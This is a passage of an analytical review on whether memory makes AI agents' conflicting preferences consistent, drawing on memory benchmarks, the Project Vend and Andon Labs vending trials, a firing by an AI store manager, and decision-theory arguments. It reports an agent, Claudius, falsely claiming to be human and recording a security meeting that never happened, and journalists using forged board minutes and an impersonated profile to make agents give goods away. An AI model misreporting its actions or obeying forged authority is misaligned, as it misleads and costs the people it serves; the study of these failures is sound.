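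The studies are not fully independent, because half of the claims that Mao and colleagues used came from *PersistBench*. The evidence is also somewhat mixed on whether newer models will solve the problem. In the ImpossibleBench experiment, notes increased cheating more in the newer Sonnet and Opus models than in the older ones. Mao and colleagues found that the newest models from four companies relied on saved claims in 40.8% of runs, down from 75.9% for their predecessors. They stress that saving a claim now multiplies the failure rate by 2.4, up from 1.6. That ratio rose because the newest models repeat far fewer claims that they never saved, but the difference in percentage points fell from about 29 to 24.

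Keeping memories away from tasks where they don't belong can prevent leakage, but it can also stop models from making full use of helpful memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tried showing models only memories whose meaning was close enough to the question. The strictest cutoff they tested eliminated leakage, but the share of cases in which models failed to make full use of helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. Warning a model to ignore irrelevant memories is a milder remedy, but less effective. When Dabas and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 this warning, the share of degraded settings fell from 50% to 33%, still well above the 7% with neutral memories.

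Asking an agent to correct its notes worked moderately well in one test by Mao and colleagues. Two rounds of correction cut its reliance on saved claims from 35.3% to 29.9%, which is about the rate for claims it never saved. Three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes afterwards, so a correction can apparently reduce an old entry's influence without removing it.

Filters make conflicting preferences less likely to appear in the same context, as do separate memories for separate users. A filter that stops the memory of a thrifty holiday from affecting a hospital's software may also hide the purchasing assistant's bargain sales from its urgent sessions.

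### Showing a model its own earlier answers

In the experiments so far, models used memory to carry a single habit into a new task. To reconcile its preferences, a model would need to see two of its own choices that conflict, and a few studies come close to this setup.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, borrowed a method from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions don't match their views. People who write an essay against their own opinion often shift toward the position they argued, especially if they felt free to refuse. The researchers had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one on an unrelated topic. They then told it to set the essay aside and rate Putin's leadership using its broad knowledge.

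GPT-4o's ratings shifted toward the position it had argued in its essay. In the second study, with 900 runs, the ratings after pro-Putin and anti-Putin essays differed by 3.2 standard deviations when the researchers dictated which essay to write, and by 4.2 when they told GPT-4o that it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful. Both differences are far larger than the effects usually found in people.

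Lehr and colleagues offer two explanations. The first, which they call a context window effect, is that text praising someone makes further praise more likely, as one would expect from a program that continues text. They accept that this may explain part of the result but argue that it doesn't predict a larger shift under apparent free choice. They see that shift as an analog of the human drive to be consistent. Cummins and colleagues reply, in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can change answers drastically and that no analog of a self is needed to explain it. In their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues present new data against this objection and deny that their original paper implied sentience.

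Whoever is right, the experiment gives little reason to expect agreement across sessions, because a model's tendency to agree with itself within a session can make separate sessions disagree more. GPT-4o became consistent with whatever it had just written, so the same weights produced a favorable view of Putin in one session and an unfavorable one in another.

Memory could also make the outcome depend on order. *PersistBench* and the other memory studies give models information about users, but *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) tests the effect of showing a model its own first answer. The model answered a question, received advice and answered again. When it could see its first answer, it was more likely to keep it and less responsive to contrary advice, and simple copying didn't explain this. A purchasing assistant with the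 same bias would agree with itself from then on, but at $8 if it saw its bargain sale first and at $12 if it saw its urgent purchase first.

Models change their stated views under outside pressure. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions, had them debate another model for ten rounds, and asked again. GPT-5's stated answers shifted in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 24.9%. Just reading political texts shifted 27.2% of Grok 4's answers. These shifts came from the arguments of other people or other models, so the study doesn't test how models handle their own contradictions.

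When the models in the study had to act by choosing a tool, the shifts after debate were 40.6% for GPT-5 and 40.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5's stated views shifted more than its tool choices, while Claude's shifted less. In a test like this, an assistant that states a single price for cables may therefore not buy at that price.

*Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025) describes chatbots that gave different answers to the same question in different languages. When researchers pointed out the inconsistency, a chatbot could admit a mistake and retract an answer, but its corrections might also be inconsistent. It could also keep both answers and deny that the two questions were of the same type. The purchasing assistant can likewise maintain that an urgent cable and a bargain cable are different goods.

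A third possible reaction is to disown the record. In an example from *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model reviewed an earlier turn in which its reasoning favored saltwater but its answer was "Freshwater." It called this suspicious and said it wouldn't have given that answer after such reasoning. It was right to be wary, because the answer had been planted. An agent reading a weeks-old note has the same problem, since it can't remember whether it wrote the note.

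Two newer benchmarks give agents conflicting records, but the records aren't about the agents' own preferences. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) contains 541 cases in which memories about a user disagree, including 193 where the user's habits differ by context. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an agent a memory that conflicts with a stored procedure, then records which one the agent follows and whether it mentions the conflict.

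*BeliefBank* (2021), an older system, shows what it takes to make memory produce agreement reliably. It stored a language model's answers to factual questions, along with the model's confidence in each. A separate program, called a constraint solver, then flipped some of the answers to break as few logical rules as possible while overturning as little as possible of what the model was confident about. Suppose the model is 90% confident that a poodle is a dog and 60% confident that a poodle is not an animal. These answers conflict with the rule that dogs are animals, so the solver flips the second, which the model is less confident about.

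The solver and its rules produced the agreement, and memory only supplied the answers. Prices would be harder to reconcile. A rule that the same cable must have one price would expose the conflict, but there is no logical reason to prefer $8, $12 or anything in between, so someone would have to decide how to choose.

No published study seems to test reconciliation across sessions. An experiment with the purchasing assistant could do it in three steps:

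1. Use the cable test to confirm that the model's prices really differ between urgent and bargain sessions.
2. In a third session, show the model both of its choices, ask it to choose again, and let it save its conclusion as a memory note.
3. Load the note into new urgent and bargain sessions. Ask about the same cable, and also about other goods that the note doesn't mention.

If the two prices agree only for the cable, the model has stored a price, but if they also move together for batteries and adapters, it has stored something more like a preference. The experiment would need two comparison groups. One would get a note based on only the urgent session or only the bargain session, because Liang and colleagues' results suggest that such a note could close the gap without the model reconciling the two prices. The other would get a note in which a manager sets the price at $10, to show whether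 the model's own reflection adds anything to an ordinary instruction.

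## What have weeks-long deployments shown?

In the best-known trials, people spent weeks talking AI shopkeepers into bad deals, and results improved after the operators added better records, rules and models. No trial has shown an agent making its own conflicting preferences agree. But nobody designed the trials to test that, and the operators often changed the setup partway through.

### A shop that kept giving discounts

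Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the main case. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. Anthropic nicknamed the agent Claudius. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit. The shop's full history would not have fit in the context window, so Claudius could write notes and read them later.

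This setup had most of what exploitation requires. Money and stock carried over between conversations, and customers could return with a new story as often as they liked. The shop mostly sold goods and didn't buy them back, though, so a customer could get a bargain but couldn't easily repeat the cable trader's round trip.

Claudius lost money for several reasons. The steepest loss came from metal cubes. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too, and Claudius bought a large batch and priced them below what it had paid. This resembles the cable trade, but Claudius quoted prices without doing any research, so missing information explains the loss at least as well as inconsistent preferences do.

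Customers also talked Claudius into issuing discount codes and giving away items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. This looks like a general tendency to give in to requests, and a shopkeeper who gives 25% off to anyone who asks is following a consistent policy, even if it is a bad one.

Claudius then let other customers use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. One sale affected another, and prices presumably moved closer together, as the argument about memory predicts, but they moved toward the price customers preferred. This may be common when outsiders supply the comparison, because a buyer has a reason to mention only colleagues who paid less. Suppliers would remind the purchasing assistant that it once paid $12 for a cable, and buyers would remind it that it once sold one for $8. These reminders could make the gap between the two prices permanent.

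An employee asked Claudius why it offered an employee discount when 99% of its customers were employees. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

This could be a cross-context inconsistency, since Claudius rejected discounts when discussing strategy and favored them when talking to customers, even though the same shop paid for them in both cases. It could also be a memory failure, if the plan was missing from Claudius's context when the next customer asked. Or Claudius may have had no settled preference about discounts, and agreed first with the critic and then with the customer. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests, and also describes learning and memory as substantial challenges in this phase. It doesn't say whether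 the plan was in Claudius's context when the discounts resumed, which would help distinguish these explanations.

How much memory could help depends on the cause. Better notes would fix the problem if Claudius had forgotten its plan. They would do less if it were pliable, because a customer's immediate request could still outweigh the note. There would be something to reconcile only if Claudius had two stable preferences.

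Claudius's notes were not always accurate either. At one point it claimed to be a human who would deliver products in a blue blazer. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never happened, and Claudius used this meeting to explain its behavior.

### Fifty dollars of credit for one dollar

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the agents running them had made a meaningful profit, and they gave discounts even when their instructions explicitly prohibited them.

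One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1. It offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. Another customer asked for $50,000 of credit for $1,000. The agent agreed, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000.

This is the closest thing to a money pump in these trials. The agent sold credit at two cents on the dollar and accepted it back at full value. After another small order, Ben had $48,987 of credit left, which on the same terms would have bought him about $2.4 million more in credit.

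Both prices came up in the same chat, and the agent listed them together in one message without noticing the conflict, so memory played no part in the mistake. An agent, at least one running on a 2025 model, can fail to recognize a conflict even when both halves are in its context.

The agent did not correct itself until someone asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable. It then sent Andon Labs an alert that estimated the Happy Hour's costs at $493,345 against $40 of revenue, and it eventually canceled the orders. The alert still counted Ben's $1,000 as a cash injection.

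Andon Labs found that reminding agents of their profit goal often helped, whether the reminder came from its own staff or from a friendly customer. It also sent the agents a daily message asking them to reflect on their goals and actions, mainly to reveal their reasoning. Andon Labs doesn't report how the agents did without this message, so they might have done worse. But regular reflection didn't stop the discounts, which is some evidence against Herd's idea that reflection and memory would be enough to make an agent coherent.

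### What improved the shop

By December 2025, when Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report came out, Claudius was doing much better. It had moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It had a database of customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and could collect payment before ordering. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as its chief executive. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart of weekly results with heavy losses in April and May and steady profits from October.

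Anthropic counts required procedures among the most effective changes. Claudius had to research a product's price and delivery time before quoting them, which tended to raise prices and lengthen waits. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory.

These changes would plausibly make prices more consistent. In the first phase, a quote depended heavily on the conversation Claudius was having. In the second, Claudius could always see the purchase cost and new requests went through the same checks, so two customers who asked for the same thing in different ways were more likely to get the same price. That consistency came from Anthropic changing what Claudius saw and did before it answered. Anthropic did not train a model for shopkeeping, and its report contains no evidence that Claudius came to value goods differently.

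After Anthropic introduced Seymour Cash, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways fell by half. But Cash approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, which means it refused only about 11%. Refusals therefore can't explain most of the drop in discounts, unless Cash was far stricter about discounts than about other requests.

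The agents seem to have replaced some of the discounts with other forms of leniency. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, although both meant giving up all the revenue from a sale. If the agents had come to care more about profit than about pleasing customers, we would expect refunds and credits to fall along with the discounts. But the shop was also growing, and more sales normally bring more refunds, so the counts alone don't show whether the agents became more willing to give them.

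Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Both welcomed a contract to fix the price of 400 pounds of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A second copy of a model is a weak check on the first. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of Cash, its chief executive.

Nobody can tell from this how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and management, opened shops in New York and London, and kept revising the system. The employees buying from Claudius also grew tired of pressing it for deals. A cleaner test would keep the same model and remove the procedures and visible costs after a few months. If prices went back to depending on the conversation, those aids had been keeping them consistent. If prices stayed consistent, Claudius must have been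 relying on something it had recorded, since its weights had not changed.

### The newsroom test

Anthropic also let outsiders try both versions of the shop. In mid-November 2025, the Wall Street Journal put the shop in its newsroom for three weeks. The Journal's columnist Joanna Stern wrote an article about it, which To Vima carries.

The first version of Claudius followed its rules strictly while only a handful of people were in the Slack channel. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them sent more than 140 messages to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and Claudius announced a free-for-all. Another invented a company rule and told it to stop charging, and all prices dropped to zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave both away, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

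The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, held out for a while. Then a reporter produced a forged company document and fake minutes of a board meeting that suspended all for-profit sales. Both agents accepted them, and everything was free again.

These episodes mostly show agents being deceived, since even an agent with perfectly consistent preferences would stop charging if it believed its owners had told it to. But they also show that rules imposed from outside only work if the agent can tell who is entitled to change them. In one of Andon Labs' other shops, people copied an employee's Slack profile and got the agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person still had to approve the final purchase.

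The first version's shift from strict to generous is harder to classify. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that its context window may have filled up, so it lost track of its goals. If that is right, a long shared history made the agent less consistent. But the number of customers and the pressure on the agent grew at the same time, which could also explain the shift.

### A handbook that the manager forgot

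Newer models may be doing better at this kind of work. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after six months the machine in Anthropic's office was running so well that it "started to become a bit boring." He now doubts that humans could do much better, though as a co-founder he is not a neutral judge.

The company's San Francisco store, Andon Market, has had more trouble. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to open a store and make a profit. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reports that the balance fell to $61,186 in five months. The store was still losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

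Luna also manages the store's human staff, and one case from August 2026 shows the effect of memory unusually clearly. It had written an employee handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days could lead to a written warning, and further lateness to dismissal. One worker was then late for 17 of 23 shifts. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* describes how Luna's response changed as Andon Labs brought more of the record to its attention:

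| Information Luna was using | Luna's response |
|---|---|
| The worker's latest message about being late | "No problem at all" |
| The handbook, after Andon Labs told it to search its memory | A verbal warning |
| The handbook, and news that formal talks had already taken place | Dismissal |

This case follows the same pattern as the two cable prices. Luna was strict when it wrote a general policy and lenient when it answered a particular person. The policy was on record but had no effect until someone told Luna to look for it, so the failure was in loading it. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* reports that Andon Labs considers poor memory one of the biggest causes of Luna's mistakes.

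But each step came with a hint. An employer who asks a manager to look up the attendance rules and reconsider a worker is probably unhappy with that worker, so Luna may partly have been agreeing with its employer. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) quotes Andon Labs saying that Luna "needed a nudge from us." People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

The press accounts also disagree on some details. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, writes that Luna had issued warnings and arranged training for months, whereas Mint reports that it excused each incident at first. Luna told Andon Labs that no earlier formal step was on file, so if Stan is right, it had forgotten its own warnings as well as its policy. Stan also identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Andon Labs identifies it as Opus 4.8 in its own post.

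In this one case, Luna's decision eventually matched its policy. That would count as reconciliation only if the change carried over, without another nudge, to the next worker who wrote in to say they were running late, and none of these accounts covers whether it did.

### Nine thousand steps of coding

Coding agents also work for a long time, but usually on one project for one person. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether long coding sessions change how a model talks about itself, which they call persona drift. They collected 57 real sessions, most of them software work, from 29 volunteers, and used one session with 9,643 agent steps to compare 23 models.

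At 12 points in that session, they copied the context and asked the model an unrelated question, such as its favorite programming language. They threw the copy away afterward so the question could not affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 meant the answer sounded fully like the standard assistant. The drift is the score after the filler minus the score after the real session. In one example, the model denied having preferences after the filler but chose Python after the coding session.

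On questions about coding, 17 of the 23 models drifted by at least 0.3 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted by 0.83 points and Claude Opus 4.1 hardly at all. Newer models vary just as much. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, while GPT-6's drift was close to zero.

Across the full set of sessions, the drift was already present at the first of ten checkpoints and declined slightly afterwards. Compaction made little difference. Ding, Yu and colleagues measured 169 compactions and found an average change of −0.03 points, well within the 0.08 they had decided in advance to treat as negligible. So a summary that discards most of the conversation apparently keeps enough of the setting to preserve the model's manner.

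The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on which model does the scoring. Across the full set, the main judge's scores showed an average drift of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5, but the averages from five judges differed even in direction. Their rankings of models by drift were more consistent.

The experiment also measures how a model talks, not what it prefers. A model that answers "Python" in one setting and "I don't have preferences" in another might still choose Python in both, so the two answers are not conflicting rankings. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual way of talking in nearly all models. But the reminder told them outright that they have no aesthetic preferences, so the result may show little more than that they follow instructions.

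Even so, shuffled sessions and unrelated sessions changed the answers about as much as the real one did, so the change came from being in a coding context at all, rather than from the particular history. This fits Trhlik and colleagues' finding that a writing task can shift a model's choices immediately. Extending a deployment by thousands of steps of the same work doesn't give the model a second setting to compare with the first.

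### Long tasks and varied tasks

Some of the most impressive long projects of 2026 were in mathematics. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of agents working under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which took dozens of agents 24 days. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long.

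Both projects lasted about as long as the newsroom test or the first phase of Project Vend, but they had little chance of bringing conflicting preferences together. All the agents worked toward one goal, and a program checked whether each step of the proof was valid. Nobody could win a concession from the checker through charm or persistence, and there were no customers who could profit if two agents valued the same thing differently.

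The checker forces agents to agree on definitions and statements. If two agents define the same mathematical object in incompatible ways, their parts of the proof won't fit together until someone changes a definition or proves that the two are equivalent. Axiom Math's project even exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. But two agents could pass every check and still disagree about whether a short proof is better than a clear one.

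The variety of contexts in a deployment matters more than its length. If an agent works in *k* kinds of context that share money or stock, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of contexts whose preferences could conflict. A shop that deals with suppliers, customers, complaints and planning has four kinds of context and so six pairs. A project with only one kind has no pairs, however long it lasts. More time gives each pair more chances to conflict, but it doesn't create new pairs.

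| Deployment | Length | Kinds of work | Could outsiders profit from a conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | About a month | Buying, pricing, customer requests | Yes |
| Wall Street Journal shop | Three weeks | Buying, pricing, customer requests | Yes |
| Andon Market | Five months by August 2026 | Buying, pricing, hiring, managing staff | Yes |
| Main ContextEcho session | 9,643 steps | Mostly one coding project | Hardly |
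| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | One proof | No |
| Finite simple groups | 24 days | One proof | No |

The two kinds of work are not entirely distinct. A long proof also involves planning, writing and repair, and an agent might weigh speed against care differently in each. An agent running a shop can do varied work without ever comparing its own decisions, as Luna's forgotten handbook shows. Personal agents such as Claude Duet and OpenAI's Dots move between one person's messages, plans and other errands, so their work is more like running a shop than writing a proof.

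## Can an agent avoid exploitation without making its preferences agree?

An agent can usually avoid exploitation even if its preferences conflict. A rule about past trades, or a fixed price, can stop a trader from repeatedly taking the agent's money. But some of these rules make the agent refuse good trades, and some work only if the agent has a record of what it gave up earlier.

### The case for becoming consistent

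Many people in AI safety have argued the opposite. They usually argue that an agent is open to sure losses unless it acts as if it maximized expected utility, and that advanced AI will act this way because it will avoid sure losses. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a cable has a utility of 10 and no cable has a utility of 0, a 70% chance of getting a cable has an expected utility of 7.

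The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) repeats his example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. That person will spend a lot of time taking taxis between the cities, because they always prefer another city to the one they are in.

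Yudkowsky also shows that the same waste can occur without a cycle of places or a scheming trader. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. Her trades don't fit any single exchange rate, since she paid 4 apples for each orange and later sold oranges for 2 and 3. The purchasing assistant does the same with cables and dollars.

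Another of his examples is a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he pays $1 million for a transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could have saved more lives for less money. To avoid such mistakes, he has to spend as if there were one price for saving a life, even if he never thinks of a number.

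Yudkowsky grants that perfect consistency usually requires too much computation. But he suggests that people may not be able to spot the remaining inconsistencies in a machine much more capable than they are.

### Two objections

Goldstein cites critical discussions of this argument by two other philosophers, Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales. Thornley objects that no theorem supports its first step. The best-known candidate is a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern about preferences that meet four conditions:

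- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and it prefers B to some other such gamble.

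An agent acts as if it maximized expected utility exactly when its preferences meet all four conditions. But the theorem isn't about losing money, so it takes a separate argument to show that breaking each condition exposes an agent to a sure loss. That is easy to show for cycles, as in the taxi example. Bales points out that nobody has shown it for continuity. The closest result is that an agent that breaks continuity might pay a penny to avoid even the tiniest risk of a bad outcome, but it gets a lower risk in return. Thornley argues that breaking completeness doesn't force a sure loss either, because an agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself with a simple rule.

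Bales also doubts that advanced AI would avoid every possible sure loss. Companies still let their boards decide by majority vote, even though this can produce cyclic preferences. Being immune to exploitative trades doesn't help an agent if nobody would offer them, and consistent preferences don't protect it from lies. The forged board minutes in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom could have fooled a shopkeeper with perfectly consistent preferences. Bales thinks a weaker claim is more plausible, that AI systems will come closer to consistency mainly in situations where someone is likely to exploit them. An always-on agent that trades with strangers every week is in such a situation.

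His last objection is that "maximizing expected utility" rules out nothing by itself, because any behavior counts as maximizing if one distinguishes outcomes finely enough. One could treat a cable during an urgent request and a cable during a bargain hunt as different goods. Selling one for $8 and buying the other for $12 would then be consistent, but the company would still be $4 poorer. So anyone making the argument has to decide what counts as the same option. That decision is easy in the purchasing assistant's case, because the company cares about how many cables and how much cash it has.

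### When the preferences have a gap

Thornley's rule is easiest to see with a preference gap, which is different from indifference. Suppose the company needs a courier and can choose between a fast one and a reliable one. If the assistant were indifferent between them, a $10 voucher from the fast courier would make it prefer that one. If its preferences have a gap, it prefers the fast contract with the voucher (A+) to the same contract without it (A), but it still can't rank either against the reliable contract (B).

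The company starts with A+. A broker offers to replace it with B, and the assistant may agree, since it doesn't prefer A+ to B. The broker then offers A in place of B, and the assistant may agree again. The company now has the fast courier again but has lost a $10 voucher. The assistant never chose an option it ranked below the one it gave up.

Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. The assistant turned down A+ when it took B, and it ranks A below A+, so it now refuses A and keeps B. Keeping B leaves it no worse off by its own ranking, because it never preferred A to B. The gap between A and B also remains, since an assistant that had never been able to choose A+ could still pick either one.

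Thornley argues that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because the agent prefers X to Y. This forces the agent to act against its preferences only if it prefers Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it also prefers X to Z, so turning down X could only lead to something worse, and an agent that knew which offers were coming would have kept X.

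A purchasing assistant rarely knows what offers are coming. If it switches to the reliable courier on Monday and that courier goes bankrupt on Thursday, it may have to choose between A and no courier. It ranks both below A+, so the rule forbids both and would need an exception for bad luck.

It also needs notes detailed enough to show that the company could have kept the fast contract with the voucher. If the note reads "switched couriers," or if there is no note, the assistant sees only A and B on Thursday and may well take A.

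### When the preferences form a cycle

Memory alone helps less when an agent has cyclic preferences. Suppose the assistant that prefers braided cables to flat, flat to coiled and coiled to braided, each by more than $1, never takes back a type of cable it has traded away. Starting with a coiled cable, it pays $1 to swap it for a flat one, pays another $1 to swap that for a braided one, and then refuses to go back to coiled.

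The trader can't repeat the round, but the company has already paid $2 and now has a braided cable, which the assistant ranks below the original coiled one. Lower fees wouldn't fix this. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a version in which the agent makes the first two swaps for free and pays only for the last. An agent that refuses the last swap loses no money, but it still ends up with something it ranks below what it started with.

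Thornley's rule is meant for gaps in preferences, but it also does better here. Under the rule, the assistant refuses the braided cable after trading the coiled one for a flat one, because it ranks braided below coiled.

| Starts with | Ends with, if it never takes back a type | Ends with, under Thornley's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coiled | Braided, $2 poorer | Flat, $1 poorer |
| Flat | Coiled, $2 poorer | Braided, $1 poorer |
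| Braided | Flat, $2 poorer | Coiled, $1 poorer |

In the right-hand column, the assistant always ends up with something it prefers to its starting point, even after paying $1. But to get there, it has to turn down a trade it wants. When it holds the flat cable, it would pay $1 for the braided one if the rule allowed it. With a cycle, the assistant therefore has to be committed to the rule strongly enough to act against a present preference, whereas with a gap the rule only settled choices that its preferences left open.

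Foresight can produce the same result without the rule. If the assistant knows the trader will make three offers and leave at the first refusal, it can work backwards. If it held the braided cable, it would pay for the coiled one, so accepting the braided cable means ending up with the coiled one and $3 less. Keeping the flat cable and being only $1 down is better, so it will refuse the second offer, and that makes the first offer worth accepting. Real traders may not leave so easily, and this calculation no longer holds if the trader comes back the next day with the same offer.

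The two cable prices act like a preference cycle. If an assistant's rule is never to pay more for a cable than it last sold one for, it will refuse to buy one for $11.99 in an urgent session after selling one for $8.01 in a bargain session. The company then has no cable for its urgent request, even though in that context the assistant would rather have the cable than the $11.99.

### Giving each context a veto

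Another option is to replace the cycle with a gap, where the agent would rather keep whichever option it has than trade it for the other. In Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019), for example, an agent with a pepperoni or mushroom pizza would rather keep it than swap it for the other kind. The agent behaves like a committee in which one member wants pepperoni, another wants mushroom, and a trade happens only when every member agrees. Wentworth shows that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options.

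The company could build such a committee out of one model. For every offer, it would ask the model for a price twice, once in an urgent context and once in a bargain context, and trade only if the offer is acceptable at both prices. The committee would buy cables for less than $8 and sell them for more than $12, so it would refuse a trader who wants to buy at $8.01 or sell at $11.99. It needs no memory of past trades, because it uses both prices in every decision.

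But the committee also passes up good trades. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell withdraw the earlier suggestion that preferences like these waste nothing. Their argument also applies to the cables. Suppose the company has $100 and no cable, and can buy a cable for $9 and later sell it for $11. The table shows what each outcome is worth at each context's price.

| Outcome | At the urgent price of $12 | At the bargain price of $8 |
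|---|---|---|
| No trades: no cable, $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Buy for $9: one cable, $91 | $103 | $99 |
| Buy for $9, sell for $11: no cable, $102 | $102 | $102 |

Both sides prefer the last row to the first, but the bargain side vetoes the purchase. If the company already had the cable, the urgent side would veto the sale. Wentworth and Lorell suggest a contract in which each side gives up one veto, leaving both $2 better off.

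The contract also works when the numbers of buyers and sellers differ. With 20 sellers at $9 and only 10 buyers at $11, accepting every offer would leave the company with 10 extra cables that the bargain side considers overpriced. So the company accepts each seller's offer with 50% probability. On average, its stock stays the same and its cash rises by $20.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps has an incentive to fill them. They present this as an intuitive sketch and note that the two sides may fail to agree on a contract if they expect different offers. In the cable example, the contract has much the same effect as a single price of about $10 in both contexts. The agent would then come close to reconciling its preferences, but its reason would be to capture missed gains rather than to avoid exploitation by a trader.

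### Planning ahead with the gap in place

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen disagrees that the agent must remove the gap, and proposes that it compare whole plans instead of single trades. The agent should discard any plan with a worse result than another available plan, pick freely among the rest, and never switch later to a plan it had reason to discard. With the cables, "don't trade" is worse than "buy and then sell," so the agent discards it. "Buy and keep" and "buy and then sell" both survive because the two contexts rank them differently. The agent therefore buys the cable and then either keeps or sells it, and it misses no sure gain.

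Petersen proves that agents following this rule avoid taking sure losses or missing sure gains, whether they replan at every step, reason backwards from the end or stick to their first plan. For agents that reason backwards, the proof also covers uncertain events if they have considered those events in advance. But it doesn't cover preferences with cycles, so the company would have to remove the cycle first, perhaps with a committee like the one above.

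The disagreement with Wentworth and Lorell depends largely on how much the agent can foresee. If the $11 buyer comes as a surprise, Petersen's agent may already have turned down the $9 cable. An agent with a single price of $10 would have bought it without knowing about the buyer. Petersen points out that agents with complete preferences can also regret a choice when an option they never considered appears. But a purchasing assistant often gets surprise offers, and a single price works well for many of them.

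Petersen has reason to want the gaps to last, since Thornley has proposed using them to build AI agents that don't resist being shut down. That proposal would fail if the rule slowly filled the gaps in, a worry Petersen calls "trammelling." For example, once the assistant has given up the fast contract with its voucher, it refuses the fast contract without one from then on, much as if it had always preferred reliability. Petersen compares this to a mule that can't rank hay and water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, its destination is predictable, but it could just as well have gone to the water. In a comment on the article, Wentworth objects that this only moves the filling-in to the start, because after picking its plan the agent acts as if its preferences were complete, and its actual behavior is what matters for safety.

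Petersen concedes that unforeseen options can fill some gaps, but proves that they can't fill all of them. If the options fall into classes such that the agent can compare any two within a class but none across classes, its choice between the best options of the different classes always stays open. That condition seems hard to meet in commerce, because money tends to make options in different classes comparable. Adding a $10 voucher to one offer may not settle the choice between a fast courier and a reliable one, but adding $10,000 probably would.

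### Sticking to earlier choices

Goldstein raises a similar question about language models, distinguishing the agent of the model from the agent of the context. A single agent behind all of a model's separate answers would have conflicting preferences. Within one conversation, though, earlier answers stay in the context and shape later ones, so a capable model can remain consistent. On this view, each conversation produces its own agent, and the same weights can produce agents with different preferences, depending on the first answers in each conversation.

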